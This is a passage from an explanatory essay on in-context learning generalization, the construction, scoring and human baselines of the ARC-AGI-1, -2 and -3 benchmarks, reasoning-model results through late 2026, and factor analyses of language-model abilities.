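All of AdA's test tasks also took place in the same world, with the same kinds of objects and rules. A stricter test would use different games altogether. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) does this by training a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing it on others such as Mastermind and mazes. A fixed strategy from the training games would be little use in the test games, so the model has to work out each new game as it plays.

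### A general algorithm or a fitted prior

Researchers disagree about whether these networks learn a general algorithm for learning or only a prior that fits their training tasks. Either could explain why a network does well on new tasks from the same source as its training tasks, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiment, where the hidden numbers for both sets of tasks came from the same bell curve. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to test the network on tasks that could never have come up in training. A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the training range gives such tasks a probability of zero, so it can at best settle on the nearest task inside that range.

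Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, ran this test with similar regression problems. They treated each task's ten hidden numbers as a direction in space and trained the network only on tasks within a certain angle of one central direction. When the angle was small, the network did well inside that range and badly outside it. When the angle reached about 120 degrees, the network did about equally well in every direction, including the opposite of the central one. With noisier data, this happened at about 135 degrees.

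The networks therefore did something that a Bayesian with the training range as its prior could not. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports this with a mathematical analysis showing that varied training tasks can let a network generalize to regions with zero probability in training. But the result is less dramatic than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions, directions within 120 degrees of the centre make up about 94% of all directions. More surprisingly, networks trained within only 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of directions, also did better than the ideal Bayesian far outside the range, though they were much less accurate there than inside it.

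Narrow training also has an advantage. Given only a few examples, the specialized networks made better predictions on tasks inside their range than ordinary least squares, a general-purpose statistical method. As in the coin example, a strong prior that matches the task makes learning faster.

Even Goddard and colleagues' most general networks had learned to solve only linear problems, the only kind used in training and testing. Willkomm and colleagues' experiments show that accuracy can drop sharply when a feature that was constant in training changes. Their transformer was right 95% of the time when a new rule combined familiar parts in a pairing left out of training. When the new rule instead changed a constant feature, such as the position of the rule's word in the phrase, accuracy was between 13% and 45%, although the network had been given just as many examples of the rule. In some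 of these cases, it could not even reproduce those examples.

Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. After six tosses, all three networks from the example predict a 0.5 chance of heads, because their formula counts heads and ignores the order. A person would probably expect heads. A network trained on every possible bias has learned a general way to estimate bias, and it keeps using that method even when only the order matters. Whether to call this a general algorithm or a fitted prior is partly a matter of wording, since the network can adapt only to what varied in training.

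Variation in training is not always enough, however. The number of repeats varied in the invented languages, but a network still could not fill in a missing "four times". The regression networks may have done better because the directions of their tasks varied continuously, whereas this network had only six numbers of repeats to learn from.

The remaining disagreement is about how far these results apply to large language models. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that such models have the same weakness and that the variety of their training data hides it. One could reply that with enough variety, almost everything people care about varies in training, so a network that generalizes only over what varied could learn almost any task we give it. Goddard and colleagues mention this strategy of broadening the training data but say that some tasks will always be left out. If the strategy works, the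 model's quick learning will be real, but it will come from the breadth of its training, as the accumulated-skill view predicts. The compact-capacity view predicts that a network can also learn quickly far outside a narrow training range. The closest result in these experiments is the partial success at 45 degrees, on problems that were all linear.

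## How the ARC-AGI tests are built and how people do on them

A network that has practised on similar tasks can look like a quick learner, so a test of quick learning should use tasks that nobody has practised. Chollet tried to write such tasks for ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation followed it with harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 (2025) and with games in ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026).

### A grid puzzle from start to finish

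The first two tests use the same format. Each puzzle usually has two to five pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver receives a new input grid and has to construct its output, including working out the output grid's size. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

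*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. In a simplified version, the first input has a strip along the top containing a blue rectangle with one hole, a red one with two and a green one with three. The grey blobs below the strip also have holes. In the output, each blob has taken the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, and nothing else has changed.

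The rule that fits both demonstrations is to count the holes in a blob, find the rectangle with the same number and copy its colour. After seeing only the first demonstration, the solver might think that two holes always mean red, or that the largest blobs turn green. In the second demonstration, the strip has a yellow rectangle with two holes and the blobs with two holes turn yellow, which rules out the first idea. A small blob with three holes also turns the same colour as a large one, which rules out the second.

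The strip in the test grid includes a purple rectangle with four holes, so the rule makes the blobs with four holes purple. A solver who had only memorized colours for one, two and three holes could not work this out, because neither demonstration included a shape with four holes.

Solving this puzzle takes several of the priors on Chollet's list, such as seeing touching cells as one object, telling inside from outside, and counting small numbers. Knowing what a key is also helps, though it is not on the list. Chollet and colleagues count symbols like these, whose meaning is defined only within the puzzle, among the hardest things for AI systems.

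### Why some puzzles are secret

ARC-AGI-1 came with 400 public training puzzles, to teach the format and the priors, and 400 public evaluation puzzles. Anyone can download and prepare for these, so competitions used a private set of 100 other puzzles. Entrants submit a program, and the organizers run it without internet access so that the puzzles cannot leak.

Commercial models can usually be used only through their companies' servers, so testing one means sending the puzzles to the company. In 2024 the foundation created a semi-private set of another 100 puzzles for this purpose. It has not published them, but Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they could leak once commercial systems have received them.

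Entrants could learn a little about even the private puzzles by changing a program and seeing whether its score rose. The four ARC-AGI-1 competitions used the same 100 private puzzles, and the organizers released about 10,000 scores on them. In the 2025 competition, entrants therefore saw only their semi-private scores until it ended.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). The designers matched the three sets so that people's average success differed by no more than one percentage point. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation puzzles were easier than the private ones, so a program could look better in development than it was.

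ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games are easier than the hidden ones and deliberately different from them, because the foundation had come to think that keeping tasks secret was not enough if they closely resembled public ones. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites Google's Gemini 3, which was given a grid puzzle as rows of numbers and called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model had almost certainly trained on ARC material, though this doesn't show that it had seen any hidden puzzles.

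The foundation does not publish public-game scores on its official leaderboard. It released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little such scores can mean.

### Making brute-force search harder

The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force program search, trying combinations of simple operations such as rotating a grid or recolouring an object. Together, the entrants solved 49% of the private set, mostly with versions of this method. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the set might be solvable with computing power and little abstract reasoning.

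This kind of search takes much more computation when the rule is longer. With 100 operations to choose from, there are a million sequences of three operations but a trillion sequences of six. ARC-AGI-2 therefore combines more rules in each puzzle. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and put each into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went. In a third, the solver has to stack shapes on one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.

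The 2020 winner, which used search, scored 17% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on that of ARC-AGI-2. The reasoning models of early 2025 also fell, to 3% or less. Since the new puzzles were harder for every method of the time, the winner's drop does not prove that they are especially hard for search.

### Games without instructions

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to find evidence by acting, whereas a grid puzzle gives the solver all of it at the start. They see a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The official prompt for AI systems begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and doesn't specify what winning involves.

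The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. The public games have six to ten levels each and 183 in total. In one game, LS20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol, moving uses up energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Players have to discover all of this for themselves.

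The designers banned letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also used programs that play at random to check that levels would rarely be won by luck, aiming for no more than one win in 10,000 tries per level. They made exceptions for introductory levels, such as the first level of LS20, which random play wins about once in 355 tries.

These rules remove many of the cues that had helped people in Dubey and colleagues' video game, but players can still draw on their experience of other games. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and analysed the 144 games that the players finished. In 37 of these games, the player compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One player thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those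 in the Mario games, then gave up the idea when it didn't work.

People could seldom work out the rules in advance from such knowledge. In only 57 of the 1,425 cases where a player came to understand a rule did they do so before it had first taken effect. More often, players tried something and revised their ideas. In a game called SC25, a player guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, and tested it. When the character later landed somewhere unexpected, the player tried other patterns and then suggested that the character's size might matter. Prior knowledge seems to have helped players decide what to test more than it gave them answers.

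### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The score measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to complete an unfamiliar game, compared with people. Every move that affects the game counts, and *Tycho* (2026) notes that restarting a level costs one action too. Reasoning and running code are free. The score for a completed level is:

level score = (human baseline / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

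The human baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed that level. If the number of players is even, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts. If the baseline is 20 actions and a system takes 40, its level score is (20/40)², or 25%.

The foundation squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions because it considered 50% too generous a score for a system that needs twice as many actions as people. Official tests stop a system when it reaches five times the human baseline, where the score would be 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

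Later levels count for more. Each level's weight is its number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first:

game score = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers

A game score also cannot exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels. The final result is the average over all games. Here is an example of a six-level game in which the human baseline is 20 actions on every level:

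| Level | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.15 (limited from 1.56) | 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.00 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 6 | Not completed | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 21 | 11.61 |

The game score is 11.61/21, or about 55%. Without the last level, the score could not have exceeded 15/21, or about 71%, however efficiently the system played the others.

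The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32. *VISTA* (2026) and *OPINE-World* (2026) both report that the official scoring program applies the limit after squaring, which matches the foundation's stated maximum of 115%.

ARC Prize made the scoring more lenient in April 2026. Until then, the baseline was the second-best player's number of actions, and the maximum score for a level was 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route. The 100% maximum also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100% overall. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) calculates that the total baseline for the 15 games republished that month rose by 11%. ARC Prize says scores rose by about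 half a percentage point.

A low score such as 11% can mean that a system completed every level but took three times as many actions as the baseline, or that it played a few levels perfectly and failed the rest. On the forum LessWrong, the user momom2 objects that squaring penalizes below-human efficiency for no good reason and makes the score most informative near the human level. The foundation uses squaring to separate near-human play from clearly worse play. This is useful for judging whether a system has matched people but less useful for tracking early progress.

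The score for a level also reaches its maximum once a system uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. It therefore cannot distinguish that system from one that uses half as many, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports for one model.

Action efficiency is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles is, because it measures how much experience a player needs. But it reflects both learning a game's rules and planning a route. In Liu and colleagues' recordings, people took an average of 95 more actions to finish a level after they understood all its main rules. That figure may be high, because the researchers told players that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. Even so, two players who learn the rules equally fast can get quite different scores if one is a better planner.

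### Average people and "100%"

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. This means that at least two people solved each puzzle or game, not that people scored 100% on average.

| Items | People tested | Average success | Items that somebody solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private set | 2 | 97% and 98% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public training set | 783 | 76% | 99% |
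| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | 946 | 64% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2, after selection | 407 | 66% | 100%, by at least two people |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Part of a panel of about 500 | 42% finished | 100%, by at least two people |

Only two people were tested on the original private set, far too few to show how an average person would do. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence of how people do on ARC-AGI-1 in *H-ARC*. They recruited 1,729 online workers and gave most of them five of the 800 public puzzles, so about ten people tried each one. Ten of the puzzles went unsolved.

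The averages in the table are for three attempts, the number Chollet originally allowed. With two attempts, the current rule for AI, the average on the evaluation set was 60%. About a third of people solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. A quarter of the evaluation group dropped out before the end. The average would be 56% if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and 69% if they had solved them. Pay depended little on success, so some participants may not have tried very hard.

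For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested people in person, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, many of which the foundation later dropped. Johnivan (2025) reported in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* that the foundation gave the human average as 60% at the launch. The paper's figures for the puzzles the foundation kept are higher, at 66% of attempts, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. These figures seem to include the public training set, which has the easiest puzzles, so the average on the hidden sets is probably lower.

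People's success on the puzzles was not clearly related to their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving instead of specialized knowledge. The result is reasonable evidence that programmers and mathematicians don't have a large advantage, but it cannot show whether knowledge that nearly all adults share affects performance.

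The rule that two people must solve each puzzle is easy to satisfy. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 20% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 62%. Most puzzles this hard would therefore qualify, and people would average only 20% on a test made up of them. A system that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 probably does better than the average tester, even though a chart that puts humans at 100% shows it 30 points behind them.

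The foundation used a similar rule for ARC-AGI-3. It tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with about ten people per game, and considered a game only if at least two of its players finished every level. All ten players finished the public game R11L, but only two of 14 finished BP35, another public game, and four more completed eight of its nine levels. ARC Prize's figures for all 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays. The hidden games are harder, so the proportion of plays that end in a complete solution is probably lower for them.

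The baseline for action efficiency is also higher than average human performance because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. On a hard level, it is the median of the few players who succeeded. momom2 likens the claim that people solve 100% and AI less than 1% to "p-hacking", the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result, and roughly estimates from the published graphs that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. The claim is misleading because it compares what at least two people out of about ten could do with a single system's average over all the games. But the accusation of p-hacking goes too far, since the foundation published its selection rule and data.

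On the other hand, the completion rates may understate what people can do. Players had about 20 minutes per game, yet half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes. Players had 90 minutes in total and earned $5 for each game they solved, so giving up on a hard game and trying another could pay better than persisting. Liu and colleagues allowed up to an hour per game, but they kept only the games that people finished, so their data can't be used to estimate how many more people would succeed with extra time.

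## Scores of reasoning models on the ARC-AGI tests, 2024 to 2026

Language models grew enormously in the five years after Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, but they hardly got better at it. According to The Decoder, Chollet points out that scores barely improved even with a model as large as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He took this to mean that larger models had memorized more skills without becoming much better at handling new problems. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this remark as a criticism of the industry's enthusiasm for language models.

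The low scores are evidence against the simplest version of the accumulated-skill view. Larger models had absorbed more knowledge but were hardly any better at learning to solve new puzzles. A defender of the view could answer that ordinary text teaches few of the skills the puzzles need, and that the models had to read the grids as rows of numbers.

### From o3 to nearly full marks on the grid puzzles

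In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* notes that it needed a great deal of computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation called the result a breakthrough, but Chollet did not think o3 had human-level intelligence. All Global News' *François Chollet Launches Nonprofit for AGI Benchmarks* reports that he expected o3 might score below 30% on the next test, even with heavy computation. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

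Chollet's forecast was right by a wide margin. In May 2025 he and his colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The size of the drop from o3's earlier score may be misleading, however, because the two scores may reflect very different amounts of reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the earlier result at $4,500 per puzzle.

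Scores on the second test then rose quickly. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, and a system from the company Poetiq had reached 54% by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers (ARC Prize, 2025). By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches at about this time. Every type of method scored between half and two-thirds lower on the second test than on the first. They concluded that AI has "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine familiar rules in new ways. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on the first test and 92.5% on the second, so the earlier drop did not come from a fundamental limit on reasoning models.

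This selection from ARC Prize's *Results* covers June to November 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
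| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Ten models on the full list score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and none scores higher, so the test can no longer rank the best models. The last few puzzles may be ambiguous or faulty.

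### From 0.5% to 100% on the games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 seemed to restore the gap between people and machines. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score it verified for a leading model was 0.51%. In July, GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

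A model that can do research mathematics but not play a simple game looks like a collection of separate skills. But the poor performance on games was partly due to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. In the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when the model could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

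In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's own methods for keeping and condensing the model's reasoning. Both the model and the harness contributed to the higher score, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. Similar settings had only tripled GPT-5.6's scores, and Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 in the standard harness.

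In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again with the adapter. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

AI systems took five years to pass 80% on ARC-AGI-1, about 11 months on ARC-AGI-2 and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. The shorter times could mean that models are getting better at learning new things, or that companies are getting better at preparing models for each new test.

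The table also suggests that doing well on grid puzzles is not enough for the games. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 differ by only about two points on ARC-AGI-2, but by 70 points on ARC-AGI-3. If one general ability to learn determined both scores, their ARC-AGI-3 scores should be closer. Harnesses may account for part of the difference. Developers may also have prepared some of these models for grid puzzles but not for games.

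### How earlier models failed

On the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Scores this low give little idea of what went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examines 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games, along with their written reasoning. The foundation wrote out a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and had a person check the findings.

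The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game CD82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus had noted by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth step that another key poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan, and it scored 0%.

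The models also mistook new games for old ones. Their reasoning compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others. GPT-5.5 treated LS20, the symbol-matching game, as Breakout, in which the player knocks down bricks with a ball, and wasted actions testing ideas from the wrong game. People make such comparisons too, like the player who thought of a Mario pipe, but the models were worse at abandoning a comparison that did not fit.

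The models could also win a level while misunderstanding its rules. In KA59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle on a simple theory of what it observed and act on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, often including the right one, but did not commit to any of them. In AR25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect and then went back to speculating about Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

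ARC Prize does not report how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate run, because its standard test run included none. Some failures that look like bad theories might have been memory failures. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, no leading model had passed the first level of CD82, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 completed all six levels in a harness that preserved its reasoning.

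If the foundation's diagnosis is right, these models had a lot of relevant knowledge and still learned slowly. Skills are useful only if the learner can tell which ones apply, and the simplest version of the view that intelligence is a repertoire of learned skills does not explain how the learner does this.

### How Astra played

Astra's notes were much more compact. In a game with a rotating hub and arms of adjustable length, it described the situation with abbreviations such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which gives the level and the hub's direction, and wrote its plans as ordered changes to the arms' lengths. In another game, a single line listed the turn, the character's position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen similar notation from other models but considered Astra's unusually precise.

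In a separate test, Astra could also run code, and it built a small collection of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

This is good evidence that Astra figured out how particular games work. A lookup table of situations and moves would not produce new rules for each game and correct them when a prediction failed. But the notes don't show how Astra acquired this ability. Training on thousands of other games could have taught it to write such notes, much as Harlow's monkeys learned a useful strategy from hundreds of similar problems.

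Astra's efficiency was more surprising. With the provider adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. Before the launch, the foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. It thought a system might finish a game but would need much more exploration than a person. Instead, leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

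This result shows that Astra does not win by brute-force trial and error, which took the curious program in Dubey and colleagues' experiment millions of actions. Astra also beat a baseline set above average human performance.

But the result does not prove that Astra learns the rules from half as much experience. Planning time did not count against Astra's score, and better planning alone can save many actions, as Liu and colleagues' recordings suggest. People also had little reason to save actions, since their pay depended on how many games they finished, not how many actions they took. A fairer measure of learning would count the actions a player takes before first stating each rule correctly. Liu and colleagues identified these moments for people, and a researcher could look for them in Astra's notes.

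### Adaptation or preparation

A high score may be weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks if it has practised on very similar ones. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues call this problem knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, so testing it on secret puzzles reveals the problem. Reasoning models, however, can adapt to tasks slightly beyond their training. A model trained heavily on public material may therefore solve secret puzzles that closely resemble the public ones but fail on tasks that differ more.

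Chollet and colleagues' main evidence that reasoning models overfit to ARC is that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour names unprompted. They could not tell how much training on ARC material had raised its score, or whether its developers had intended that training. They still credit reasoning models with some real fluid intelligence, and see it as a sign of progress that this kind of overfitting is possible at all. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* is harsher, and describes how specialized systems turned abstraction into an optimization problem.

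The same report argues that AI can reliably automate a task if the model's training covers the subject well and the task provides feedback that a program can check. Games provide such feedback, because the software registers when a player completes a level. By May, people and AI systems had played ARC-AGI-3 games more than a million times. A company could have trained a model on thousands of imitations of the public games, as the foundation believes happened with the grid puzzles, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any did.

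Astra could not have reached 99.9% by memorizing solutions to the public games, because the hidden games are different. There is some evidence that models could learn such games before Astra. In July, Zeng and colleagues reported a score of 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing the models' weights. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. But they reran the games that had lower scores with the stronger model and kept the higher scores, and the models could have been trained on the public games beforehand.

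A different set of unfamiliar games would be a useful check on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. In August, Clark (2026) described DiG-bench in *Import AI 469*. It tests whether players can discover undocumented facts about new situations. Models succeeded 20% of the time on its seventh tier, while some people scored 100% on the tests. These results predate Astra. Clark guessed that AI would match people by mid-2027. If Astra did nearly as well on DiG-bench as on ARC-AGI-3, it would be much less likely that training for one particular format explains its ARC-AGI-3 score.

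Even then, researchers could not tell from scores alone how Astra came to learn quickly. One company could train a model on a million invented games and another could train a model on none, and both models could score 99.9% on the hidden games. The first model would probably have much larger priors, but the scores would be the same. Researchers with access to the training data could search it for similar games. Better still, they could train a second copy of the model without any such games and see how far its score fell. Similarly, larger models score higher on the grid puzzles, but Vahdati and colleagues could not tell whether this came from better reasoning or from contaminated training data and specific preparation.

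The speed of the rise is also consistent with both views of intelligence. In the standard harness, the best OpenAI score went from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. Yudkowsky and others who believe in a compact core of intelligence expect sudden jumps like this, but a company that started training on games would see one too. By the middle of November, Google and Anthropic also had models that scored above 97%. All three companies might have found the same general improvement or been preparing for the same well-known test.

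### Reactions to Astra

Some industry leaders saw Astra as the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. It also lists results where Astra was far from perfect, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. These percentages are not directly comparable with ARC-AGI-3 scores, but they show that Astra's success on the games did not extend equally to all other tasks.

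The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. He thought the main open question was how robust this ability is. He suspected that Astra would do best where a program can check the answer and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. This agrees with Chollet and colleagues' two conditions for automation, but the ARC games cannot test this prediction because they all have definite goals.

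Chollet's assessment has become more favourable since his remarks of 2024, though some of his main doubts remain. In late 2025, the abstract of his talk (Chollet 2025, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*) stated that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations were still science fiction. In September, the foundation described Astra as a step change in what leading models could do and meaningful progress towards generalization, but not as AGI. Chollet was an early reviewer of that statement.

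Astra does not refute his claim about pretraining, since reasoning models also receive other training. The remark about science fiction now looks wrong. Faisal reports that in December the foundation itself cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The organizers said such work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including planning and exploration.

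### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will address what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe the test's theme as open-ended innovation. The foundation has also been considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

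Invention will be harder to score than a game. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and goals, so the foundation can count the actions a player takes to finish. An open-ended task has no agreed endpoint, so someone has to judge whether an idea is new and good. Prior knowledge is also harder to control for, because an idea that seems new to the judges may have been in the model's training data.

The new theme also doesn't fit well with the earlier tests' principle that tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI, because many people would find it difficult to invent something on demand. If the foundation is turning to invention because it can no longer write easy puzzles that the best models fail, that would be a step towards Chollet's criterion for AGI. But the criterion covers every kind of task, and researchers can still find easy ones that AI fails. For example, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on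 ARC-AGI-3, but a month later it did much worse than people on the November 2026 test that combined sight and sound.

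## Correlations between puzzle scores and other abilities across models

One model's uneven results can have many causes, so researchers also look for patterns across hundreds of models. If quick learning is largely separate from accumulated skill, the models with the highest scores on knowledge tests should often not be the best at new puzzles. If quick learning comes from accumulated skill, models that score higher on knowledge tests should also score higher on new puzzles. The second pattern is harder to interpret, because a better learning mechanism would also help a model absorb more knowledge during training.

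### Factor analysis

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for such correlations. When there is one factor, a test's loading is the correlation between its scores and that factor. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.9, an arithmetic test has one of 0.8, and the tests have nothing else in common, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for the vocabulary test. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance across a set of tests. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance.

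Neither method identifies a cause. Scores may vary together because of a single mechanism, or because many separate things improve at the same time.

### One factor or several

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict text. Models further trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models.

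Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that it accounted for 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that it accounted for nearly 80% across 77 models that had only been pretrained. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten widely used tests, and suggests that many of these tests measure the same thing.

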